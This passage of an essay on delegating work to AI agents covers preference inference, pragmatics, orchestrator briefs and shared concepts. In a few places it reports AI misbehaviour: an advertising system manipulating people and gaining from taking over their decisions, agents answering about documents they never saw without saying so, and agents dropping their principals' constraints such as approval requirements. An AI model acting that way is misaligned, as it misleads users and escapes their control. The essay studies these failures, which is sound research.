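*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, which shares an author with the 2017 paper, contains part of an answer. If two physical theories make identical predictions, a physicist can use either one, but two accounts of a client that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite staircases. Physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, and a degenerate law answers that badly, which weakens the contrast. But they can often create those conditions and observe the result. When the delegate observes the client in a new situation, it only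 learns more of her policy, which it still has to split into wishes and mistakes.

Program length also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result is false in some languages, such as one designed to write the sensible pair as the single symbol 0. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign are short, and acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

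The designer of such a language would already need to know the sensible pair, so the language would build in the normative assumption rather than remove the need for it. Still, a delegate might succeed if its concepts made ordinary human wishes short to express and perverse ones long, because a preference for simplicity would then guide it well.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Counting running time as well as program length still favours the explanation in which the client wants nothing, because its planner takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs but still allows mixtures of them.

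### What people already assume about one another

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that current methods of inverse reinforcement learning cannot establish a reasonable reward function, "no matter how powerful they become", unless somebody builds in normative assumptions. They connect this with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without extra premises. Their result supports premise 3 more strongly than the information ceiling does, at least for behavioural evidence. The ceiling leaves open the possibility that more evidence could fill the gap, but in their result the gap remains even when the delegate has *all* the behavioural evidence.

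Armstrong and Mindermann also concede that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. A delegate with the same assumptions would be no worse placed than a human carpenter to infer what its principal wants. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would be enough and that data could supply the rest.

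Researchers have already built some kinds of human error into their models. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work the paper summarises, assumed that people may plan short-sightedly or overvalue immediate rewards, and inferred those biases along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assume that people plan a little, act, and then plan again, which lets an algorithm infer a goal even from a failed attempt. For example, a client who carries a rail to the site, finds that the brackets are too short and gives up presumably wanted a rail. Each model covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of.

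An observer could also look inside the principal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting very confidently, though only one unlikely hand could beat hers. She stays in. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same move. The observer could tell which is true by checking whether her decision procedure relies on the cards or on Bob's manner. But that requires knowing what each part of the procedure stands for, which is a hard problem in its own right for a human brain. It may be easier when the principal is also software.

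### The trouble with modelling mistakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without the theorems. In his "easy goal inference problem", the solver has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

In his view, the main difficulty is modelling human error. A delegate that only has to copy the client needs no such model, because it can leave out the handrail as she would. To do better than she would, it needs an error model to tell it which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to drop. Predicting her more accurately does not help with this decision, because all six explanations of the missing handrails already predict her behaviour perfectly.

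Christiano doubts that describing human imperfections is any easier than describing human behaviour in full. He also doubts that the question always has an answer, since people's decisions come from intertwined processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If he is right, there is less reason to hope that Occam's razor will help, because the shortest program for a person's behaviour need not contain a separate part for what she wants.

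He makes an exception for narrow tasks. He thinks existing methods work well enough where people act roughly rationally and their errors are simple, as in driving from one place to another. He does not expect them to work as well for designing a city or running a company. Much of the work one software agent gives another is closer to driving, although a subagent's narrow task, such as writing code for a company's payment system, may have broad consequences.

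A capable subagent can also distort the evidence it uses to infer what its principal wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an advertising system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. In their model, an agent that maximises the inferred reward of an imperfectly rational person always has something to gain by taking over that person's decisions. As the agent gets better at influencing her, her behaviour reveals less about what she wanted beforehand.

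### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Suppose the designer makes a normative assumption and it is correct. Some ambiguity remains, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much. Three kinds of change to a reward function leave its ranking of all policies untouched:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
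- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, the weight that a person gives to the next period relative to this one. The additions cancel over time.

If a person is noisily rational in the standard sense, her policy determines her reward function up to redistribution and potential shaping. The delegate may not know her exact reward function, but it ranks every plan as she would.

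A principal who always chooses optimally reveals less about her preferences than one who sometimes makes mistakes. A client who always chooses oak never shows whether she would prefer pine or steel if the oak ran out. If she sometimes picks pine or steel by mistake, how often she picks each one shows how much she minds it, provided the delegate has the right model of how she makes mistakes.

The guarantee also requires the delegate to use the reward function in the environment where it learned the function. Suppose half of all timber deliveries are knotty. A client who gets 2 units of satisfaction from clear timber and none from knotty timber places the same orders as a client who gets 1 unit from either, so the ambiguity is harmless. If a new supplier's timber is knotty only one time in ten, an order from that supplier is worth 1.8 units to the first client but still 1 to the second, and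 the delegate cannot tell from earlier behaviour which client it has.

Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount factor changes. Imagine a client with a discount factor of 0.95 who may or may not assign a loss of 950 units to a year with builders in the house and a gain of 1,000 to the year after. Discounted by one year, the gain is worth 950, so it cancels the loss, and her decisions don't reveal whether she assigns these values. A delegate that plans with a discount factor of 0.96 values the gain at 960, which leaves a surplus of 10. If a handrail is worth only 1, the delegate has a much stronger reason to bring in builders than to fit the rail.

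Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest such change to the environment removes any guarantee. Two reward functions that fit the original behaviour equally well can be as far apart as possible in the new environment, at a distance of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This matters for delegation because the work is usually in a new setting, as when a client hires a stair-builder for a new house.

A companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), shows that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount factor or how the environment works can lead the delegate to infer a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. Small errors in the observed policy can be as damaging. A mistake about how noisy the person is does no harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

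These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and few clients care a thousand times more about builders than about handrails. Skalse and Abate note that a delegate might avoid some of these problems by considering only a restricted set of reward functions that includes the true one. Choosing that set well again requires prior knowledge of what people tend to want.

### Showing against telling

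A principal may have to decide whether to describe her wishes or hand over a record of her choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two in an online experiment with adults in the United States. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and later made 13 new choices themselves. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received only the 13 earlier choices, and another received only the written instructions. Participants could earn a bonus from the agents' decisions, which gave them a reason to write clearly. Ellis and Huang analysed data from 267 people, after excluding six whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

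The agent given the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new decisions, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. The difference is small but statistically clear, and GPT-5.4 gave similar results. Two well-chosen earlier decisions were enough for an agent to predict as accurately as one given the written instructions.

An agent with no information about the participant scored 65%, against 50% for random guessing. The model's defaults therefore added 15 percentage points, more than the further 9 added by all 13 choices. Some of those defaults were easy, since a few of the questions had an answer that almost everybody would give.

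The written instructions fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a description based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent using that description scored 73%. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as the participants' own. Choices worked better than instructions for 46% of participants and worse for 28%, with the rest tied. When participants whose two agents performed differently were asked to pick one, only 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

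The experiment favours behavioural evidence in some ways. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so the agents hardly had to apply what they had learned to different kinds of choices. Ellis and Huang also suggest testing choices with more dimensions, and situations in which what people say differs from what they do, for example because they overvalue the present. They note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in those situations.

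Some of the lotteries raise that difficulty. One pair offered a smaller prize for certain or an 80% chance of a larger one. Another offered a 25% chance of the smaller prize or a 20% chance of the larger. The second pair divides each chance of winning in the first by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice, a person who takes the certain prize should also take the 25% chance. Many people switch to the larger prize instead, a pattern related to the Allais paradox. Choices had their largest advantage over instructions among participants who departed from the standard theory most often, and an agent scored a point for reproducing a participant's switch. People disagree about whether switching is a mistake, but if it is, the agent scored that point for copying an error that a better delegate would have corrected.

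## Shared priors from language and context

People rarely have to infer one another's wishes from behaviour alone, because they can also talk. When they talk, they choose their words for a particular kind of listener. A client who orders "a staircase to the upper floor" does not add that the steps should be level, because she expects any carpenter to know that. She is choosing among things that carpenters already build, and the carpenter can settle most of the details by following local custom.

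The main reply to premise 3 starts from people's habit of writing instructions for readers who will fill in the gaps. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text written for such readers, and a model that predicts this text well must have learned much of what its writers took for granted. If the reply is right, then before the principal writes anything, a delegate built on such a model already has most of the assumptions that premise 3 requires.

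### How listeners fill gaps

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this in 1975. According to his cooperative principle, people in a conversation contribute what its purpose requires and expect the same of each other. Grice divided the principle into several maxims, and the maxim of Quantity matters most for delegation. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus summarise it as saying that speakers are as economical as possible while still conveying everything necessary. A listener who counts on this can learn from what a speaker leaves out. If a client asks for carpet on the bottom three steps, the stair-builder concludes that she wants the others bare, although she never said so.

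She could add "and on the rest, if there is any left over" and cancel the inference that she wants carpet only on the bottom three steps, without contradicting herself. Linguists use this property, called cancellability, to tell inferences from context apart from literal meaning. The carpet on the bottom three steps is part of the literal meaning, so she cannot take it back as easily.

How much a speaker needs to say depends on common ground, the information that speaker and listener share and know they share. If the client and the stair-builder have stood in the hall together and looked at the front door, the client doesn't need to mention it. If only the client has seen the hall, her order has to mention the door. The builder can't infer it from a general knowledge of staircases, because it is a fact about one house.

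### A blue square, a blue circle and a green square

The rational speech act model, developed by the cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Michael Frank, turns Grice's account into a calculation. Suppose a speaker wants to point out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. She may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and the listener initially considers the three objects equally likely. A literal listener who hears "blue" rules out the green square and gives each of the other two a probability of 50%.

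A pragmatic listener also considers what the speaker would have said for each object she might have meant. In the model, the speaker chooses each word with a probability proportional to the chance that it would lead a literal listener to the right object.

| Object she means | Chance that each true word leads a literal listener to it | How often she says "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" 1/2, "square" 1/2 | 1/2 |
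| Blue circle | "blue" 1/2, "circle" 1 | 1/3 |
| Green square | "green" 1, "square" 1/2 | Never |

The odds are therefore 1/2 to 1/3, or 3 to 2. The pragmatic listener puts 60% on the blue square because a speaker who meant the circle would more often have said "circle".

Both listeners heard the same word, so the extra 10 percentage points come entirely from the pragmatic listener's model of the speaker. If she always chose the most helpful word, "blue" would certainly mean the square. If she picked a true word at random, the chance of the square would return to 50%. If she did not know the word "circle", she would have to say "blue" whenever she meant the circle, and the chance of the square would drop to one in three. A listener who wrongly assumed that she knew the word would pick the square and be wrong two times in three.

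Bohn and Frank, in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, write that such inferences assume speakers are cooperative and rational, consider the alternatives, and choose the most informative one. These are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behaviour. The rational speech act model illustrates premise 3's "unless" clause, because the word becomes better evidence only for a listener who already has the right model of the speaker.

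People adjust this model to the speaker. In *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants were less likely to read implied meanings into a child's words than into an adult's. In their own experiment, 96 people played a similar game of shapes and colours with two partners, one who chose words with the listener in mind and one who picked true words at random. Participants mostly read implied meanings into both partners' words. This was reasonable, because even the random partner meant the expected object in two-thirds of the ambiguous trials. But their confidence rose over time with the first partner and fell with the second.

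### What silence tells a stair-builder

The same reasoning applies to a client who leaves something out. Suppose that 95% of clients want a handrail but mention it only 10% of the time, because they expect one anyway. The other 5% want no rail, know that this is unusual, and mention it 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 clients, 865 will say nothing about rails, and 855 of those will want one. A client who doesn't mention rails therefore has a 98.8% chance of wanting one, up from 95%.

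If the client says nothing about six preferences of this kind, the chance that the default staircase is entirely right rises from 74% to 93%. This is the strongest form of the reply to premise 3, because people with unusual wishes tend to speak up, and a delegate that knows this can treat silence as consent to the defaults.

Inferring from silence works only if the client and delegate agree about what the client would have mentioned. If clients forget their unusual wishes as readily as their ordinary ones, the delegate learns nothing from silence, and the figures go back to 95% and 74%. A delegate that still treats silence as consent will build the same staircase, but it will be wrong about the rail four times as often as it expects and will see less reason to ask.

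### A speaker who breaks the convention

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models deal with this kind of speaker. A model receives written instructions for building with coloured blocks on a grid. It might be told to stack three blue blocks, then to "stack two blocks" to the left of that tower. The second instruction does not give a colour. People usually assume that an unstated colour or height matches the structure they have just built.

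Two fictional speakers each give 20 instructions, 12 of which omit a colour or a number. Pragmatic Pia omits a detail only when the usual assumption supplies it correctly, but that assumption is right for only 4 of Literal Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model sees the structure the speaker intended, so it can learn which speaker to trust.

In one experiment, models rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure. In the other, they could ask one question per instruction and always got a correct answer. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The last three columns of the table come from this second experiment.

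| Model | Usual assumption kept with Pia | Kept with Lisa | Drop in certainty with Lisa | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Structures correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

The figures for Pia support the reply. The models nearly always filled the gaps as a person would, without being told how or shown examples. When the instructions were complete, they built more than 95% of the structures correctly for either speaker and stayed confident, so they did not start to distrust everything Lisa told them.

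The models also kept applying the ordinary prior to Lisa, even though it failed two times out of three. That is not clearly a mistake in the first experiment, because they had to guess and no other colour or height was an obviously better guess. But they should have become less certain. GPT-5.1 did so most clearly of the three models and Claude hardly did, while human participants did so more than any model. Gemini stayed distrustful for too long and was still less sure of Pia when she came second.

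The second experiment let the builder ask about omissions, but none of the models used this option well. A builder that made no other errors would score 340 points by asking Lisa about every omission and Pia about none, or 240 by always applying the usual assumption and never asking. The models' averages work out to about 225 for Claude, 184 for GPT-5.1 and 166 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 had identified Lisa as unreliable but never asked her anything. Gemini and Claude asked both speakers nearly equally often, so their questions depended on the omission and hardly at all on who made it.

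The scores call for some caution because each model received only 160 instructions in the second experiment. Some errors also had nothing to do with missing information, since Gemini asked about nearly every omission and still got one structure in seven wrong. The comparison with humans is loose too, because people lost no points for asking questions and received no answers. The forty people who asked at least one question, half of the original sample, asked on 37% of Lisa's trials and 28% of Pia's.

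When asked to compare the speakers, the models said that Lisa had left out more information, though both had left out the same amount. The models had noticed that something was wrong with Lisa's instructions, but they did not identify how her habit of leaving things out differed from the other speaker's. A delegate would need to know this to interpret her omissions correctly.

### Shared weights and shared context

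The models had no prior information about Pia and Lisa. When an orchestrating agent hands work to a copy of itself, the copy seems much better placed to infer the objective, because both run on the same weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) and therefore have the same prior.

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a common prior can help. Its agents prepare meals in simulated kitchens without communicating, so each has to guess which steps the others will take on. They all run the same algorithm, which initially favours steps that take less time. This informed prior helped more than learning did. Pairs that kept their first guesses throughout needed about 38 time steps to finish, while pairs that began with no preference and learned by watching each other needed about 50. Pairs that began with the informed prior and also learned needed about 35.

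But those agents could all see the whole kitchen, and a software subagent usually sees much less than its orchestrator. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary subagent, which starts fresh, from a fork, which inherits the parent's full context. A fresh copy of the orchestrator shares its prior about what people generally mean by a request, but lacks context such as what this user ruled out twenty minutes ago.

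An orchestrator and executor that share weights also share gaps in knowledge. Stojanovska and colleagues ran both on the same model. When GPT-5 had to delegate, the medium it added to the user's question, such as "novel" or "song", was correct 93% of the time for books that came out before its training cutoff and 6% of the time for later ones. Asked about a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, it told the executor to find the release year of a song with that title, and the executor correctly returned 2015. The executor had understood the brief, but it could not have caught the mistake from its own prior, because the novel came out after its training cutoff too.

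Passing on the full context can mislead a subagent. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), a study led by Jundong Hu, examines forks that inherit a conclusion the parent has since abandoned. Some smaller models acted on the outdated conclusion even though their evidence contained the correct answer.

A stronger model from another developer may lack both the context and the prior. It may know more about the world and still have different expectations about what an orchestrator would bother to mention. In the three-object game, a listener who believes that the speaker always picks the most helpful word is certain that "blue" means the square. If the speaker instead chooses words in proportion to their helpfulness, as in the table, that listener is wrong 40% of the time. Naszadi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024) hypothesise in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* that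 communication benefits when partners reason at matching levels.

There is some indirect evidence that models from different developers have different habits. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) suggests that models sometimes do better in their developer's own software because the developer has tuned them to its tools and style of instruction. This concerns the fit between a model and its tools, so a direct comparison of briefs between related and unrelated models would be more informative.

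### Briefs that are too short

A short brief can look complete to an orchestrator because it has already read the user's request, made a plan and perhaps looked at dozens of files. In Grice's terms, the brief includes everything necessary for a listener who shares the orchestrator's common ground, but the subagent does not share it.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this problem in a commercial product. A lead agent splits up a research question and sends subagents to research the parts in parallel. At first the developers let it write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025, all reasonable readings of the instruction. The subagents needed to know which shortage the lead agent meant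 and what the others were doing, rather than to understand English or semiconductors better.

The developers solved much of this by teaching the lead agent to write longer briefs, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. On Anthropic's internal tests, a system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90%. The company still considered such systems a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context, such as most coding. Other guidance also recommends fuller briefs. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* require every subagent prompt to be self-contained, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises stating the success criteria and when to stop and report uncertainty.

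Longer briefs help only if the orchestrator knows which details to include. Srivastava and colleagues had models build AI agents for a simulated business. An orchestrator interviewed the client and then wrote instructions for a coding subagent, which could not see the interview. The orchestrator knew that the finished agent would receive documents in a field called "file_data", but in 29 of 292 builds it never passed the name on. In one of those builds, the subagent's code looked for the documents under "content", "data" and "b64", all sensible guesses, and the finished agent never saw the documents it was supposed to check.

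This is a missing gap, as in the staircase example. The name was arbitrary, so a prior learned from other people's code favored the wrong answers, and a more intelligent subagent would only have made more plausible guesses. On the task where most of these losses occurred, the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others averaged 0.44.

More capable orchestrators did leave smaller gaps to begin with. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 did best, never losing the name in 18 relevant builds each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost it in 4 of 18, and GPT-OSS-120B in 8. These results are consistent with the argument against the intelligent delegate, which concerns what the delegate can do about an existing gap, but they weaken premise 1 for tasks of this kind. Field names are easy to count, however, and Srivastava and colleagues expect that orchestrators also failed to pass on context that nobody could measure.

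Recent models still lose track of what information others have. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had separate files and worked for different principals. Agents asked peers to analyse documents that only the asking agent had. Some peers pointed this out, but others answered from assumptions in the request without saying they had never seen the document. Agents that delegated part of a task often dropped or changed their principal's constraints, such as a price ceiling or a requirement to get approval.

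Some of those principals had opposing interests, so they lacked the cooperation that Grice's account depends on. A buyer's agent that treats a seller's silence about defects as evidence of good condition relies on a convention the seller may be exploiting. A subagent and its orchestrator normally work for the same principal, so this problem matters less within a single system.

Researchers still disagree about whether better models will solve these problems. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues sorted more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs into 14 kinds of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better base models will be "insufficient to address the full taxonomy". *ToMAS* (2026) reports that most of the failures came from specification and coordination rather than from weaknesses in the underlying models. But that classification does not show that a better model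 would have failed too. A vague brief counts as a specification failure regardless of which model reads it, and a stronger orchestrator might not have written it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to another system and found that Gemini 3 Flash had consistently fewer failures than the other two models tested.

### Principals whom the prior does not fit

A prior that fits most people works worst for unusual people, such as the clients who depart from two defaults. On Grice's account they fare better, because an unusual client can say what she wants. If she mentions each unusual wish 80% of the time, independently of the other, she conveys both in 64% of cases.

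In 4% of cases she mentions neither. The delegate then interprets her silence as consent and is 93% sure of a staircase that is wrong in two respects. It would have been only 74% sure if it had inferred nothing from her silence. The clients most likely to stay silent are those who do not know that their wishes are unusual. Someone from a country where every staircase has closed risers will not think to ask for them. An orchestrator that has worked with "file_data" for an hour may similarly fail to notice that the name is odd.

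Several experiments bear on this objection, though none measures it directly. Lisa gave instructions in an unusual way, but the structures she wanted were ordinary. In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, defaults that had worked for familiar books did harm when the models were given recent books they didn't know, but that result concerns unfamiliar books rather than unusual principals. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment comes closest, because written instructions lagged furthest behind choices for the least conventional participants. That fits the objection, since written instructions leave more for the prior to fill in, but those participants may also have found their preferences harder to describe.

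People adapt to unusual partners by learning about each one. Mayn found in two kinds of experiment that people rapidly build a model of a speaker's competence and update it as they interact. A delegate could do the same, starting with a prior over kinds of client. Suppose it believes that one client in ten never mentions unusual wishes, while the rest mention them 80% of the time. If it discovers an unusual wish that a client left out, the chance that she never mentions such wishes rises from 10% to 36%. After a second omission, the chance is 74%, and the delegate should stop treating her silence as consent and start asking.

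This requires the delegate to receive feedback and remember it. A subagent that starts fresh for each task begins with the ordinary prior every time, no matter how often earlier subagents misread the same principal. The rules in *MS-Eval* partly address this problem, since under them the orchestrator should resume an existing subagent when it already has relevant context.

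## Whether capable learners share human concepts

Knowing that 95% of clients want a handrail helps a delegate only if the delegate and the client have the same concept of a handrail. Carpenters and clients usually do, since they have similar bodies and have used the same kinds of stairs. A neural network has no experience of using stairs, so the reply to premise 3 also needs a reason to expect very different learners to arrive at the same concepts.

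### Information that matters at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed such a reason, the natural abstraction hypothesis, and announced a project to test it in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021). His argument begins with physics. Suppose someone knows almost exactly how the molecules in a box of gas are moving. Every collision magnifies the small remaining error, and soon the knowledge is useless, except for a few quantities that collisions leave unchanged, such as the total energy and the number of molecules. Only those quantities then help predict how the gas will affect things outside the box. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on the gear's angle of rotation.

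The hypothesis makes three claims. For most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. People's everyday concepts are such summaries. Many different kinds of learners will settle on roughly the same summaries, because information that matters in many places probably matters for whatever a learner is trying to do.

A follow-up study gave the first claim some support. It used randomly connected networks of variables with simple linear relationships, and compared distant regions of 110 variables. The information connecting two regions had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. The study gives little evidence for the second claim, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

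### Pointing instead of describing

If the hypothesis is right, a capable delegate already has the concept of a usable staircase. The client can indicate it with a word, a sketch or a couple of examples instead of defining it. Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that no two are arbitrarily close together, so an imprecise indication is enough to single one out. He thinks people could not otherwise learn a new word from as few examples as they do.

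If the client might plausibly mean any of a thousand concepts, identifying the right one takes about ten bits. Marklund and colleagues' theorem can require millions of bits because it assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

A concept can also stay the same while a delegate learns more about what it refers to. When people discovered under a microscope that wood is made of cells, they kept the same concept of a tree. A stair-builder that knows much more than the client about how timber rots can still understand what she means by stairs that last.

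Both sides need the concept, however. Wentworth gives the example of a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island, which would have no concept of snow. Even a perfect match of concepts leaves some gaps, since a delegate can know exactly what "usable" means without knowing that one of the users will have a walking frame.

### When the client's concept has no counterpart

Wentworth's earlier essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a complication. People infer most of what they care about from what they see and hear, including trees, cars and other people with feelings, and they care about these things rather than their impressions of them. The client wants her mother to be safe on the stairs, not just to look safe. Her values are therefore defined over things in her own model of the world, and that model may be wrong.

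Wentworth imagines someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy. Suppose our client believes that a staircase facing the front door lets good luck run out of the house, and she wants to keep it in. No such luck exists, so the stair-builder can't keep it in. The builder could turn the stairs around, in line with her belief, or guess what she would want if she gave up the belief, but neither is quite what she cares about.

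A delegate that adopts the client's model of the world will share her mistakes and predict badly. If it uses a better model, the things she cares about may not appear in it. Greater capability can make this second problem worse, because the delegate's model may become less like hers as it improves.

Asking the client to judge the results does not avoid the problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but overlooks killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that people mainly want mass killings kept out of the news. Similarly, a client choosing among photographs of staircases cannot see a rotten joist behind the plaster. She could judge the builder's proposed actions instead, but then she would have to predict their effects using her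 own model.

The natural abstraction hypothesis would solve part of this problem. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern people call a tree. It seems that such an alien could also recognise staircases, but probably not luck.

### Other ways to divide up the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, holds that a capable mind may use concepts quite different from human ones. Some commenters on Wentworth's project shared part of this doubt, pointing out that cultures, and even academic fields within one culture, use different concepts although human brains are nearly identical.

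One commenter described traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by tracking the position of a third against the stars. The third island is sometimes imaginary, though some anthropologists took it for an emergency refuge. The navigators, in turn, found Western maps extremely hard to understand. Both methods work, which fits another commenter's distinction between *useful* and *unique* abstractions. Many sets of concepts may be useful for the same task, but pointing is easy only if client and delegate use the same set. The second commenter also noted that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that a superintelligent AI might have natural concepts that nobody has invented yet.

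Some human concepts also seem less natural than others. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas the concept of justice probably also depends on social instincts with a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. Wentworth agrees, however, that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. Anyone who wants to predict what courts will do needs something close to the human concept of justice, even if its origins are arbitrary.

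The case that language models learn human concepts is more direct, because predicting what people write requires the distinctions people make, whether or not those distinctions are natural. When the delegate is a language model, the reply to premise 3 therefore doesn't need most of Wentworth's hypothesis.

### Two definitions of a usable staircase

Two concepts can agree on every ordinary case and differ on extreme ones. Suppose the stair-builder has learned from thousands of floor plans that a staircase is usable if twice the height of a step plus its depth is about 63 centimetres. Architects have used rules like this since the seventeenth century. The client means by "usable" that an adult can walk up the stairs with a child on one arm. Each staircase below climbs 2.7 metres.

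| Staircase | Step height | Step depth | Twice height plus depth | Floor length | Usable by the rule | Usable for the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public building | 15 cm | 33 cm | 63 cm | 5.6 m | Yes | Yes |
| House | 18 cm | 27 cm | 63 cm | 3.8 m | Yes | Yes |
| Steep attic stairs | 27 cm | 22 cm | 76 cm | 2.0 m | No | No |
| Optimised to save floor space | 30 cm | 3 cm | 63 cm | 0.24 m | Yes | No |

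If the definitions agree on every staircase in the builder's records, studying those records more closely will not reveal where the definitions differ. The difference appears only when the builder looks for the shortest staircase that satisfies the rule and produces a wall with ledges 3 centimetres deep. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, with the builder's concept of a usable staircase as the proxy.

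Wentworth could reply that the rule is only a verbal definition. He accepts that two definitions can be arbitrarily close yet different, but thinks people's intuitive concepts don't work that way. Wider background knowledge helps with this example, because a builder that also knew about feet and knees would reject the ledges at once. Present-day language models know about both.

Sharing human concepts helps less when the concepts themselves don't fit a new situation. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned everything above the land, to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, the law eventually changed so that landowners could not forbid flights overhead. A delegate with exactly the traditional concept of ownership could not have derived the new rule from that concept alone. Wentworth expects that a good theory of abstraction would let people detect when new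 conditions break a concept, but detecting the break would not determine what the concept should become.

### Do models converge on one another?

Researchers can compare existing models to test the claim that different learners settle on the same summaries. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, and two networks count as similar if they place the same items close together.

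Huh and colleagues gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same for both. Better language models agreed more with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weaker ones did. But even the closest match between a language model and a vision model had a score of only 0.16, which means they shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

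They explain the trend by arguing that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are better at finding the best one, and that networks favour simple solutions. Their mathematical argument assumes that every kind of observation captures everything about an event, which they admit is unrealistic, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when two models receive different information, their agreement is limited by the information their inputs share. This is close to premise 2.

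*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later showed that larger networks can score higher on these measurements even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is that wider networks produce more chance similarity on some measures. Another is that researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions and scoring the mismatched pairs.

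They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a measure that compares all the similarities between items, the correlation between a pair's agreement and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree about which items are close together, but not about the distances between them.

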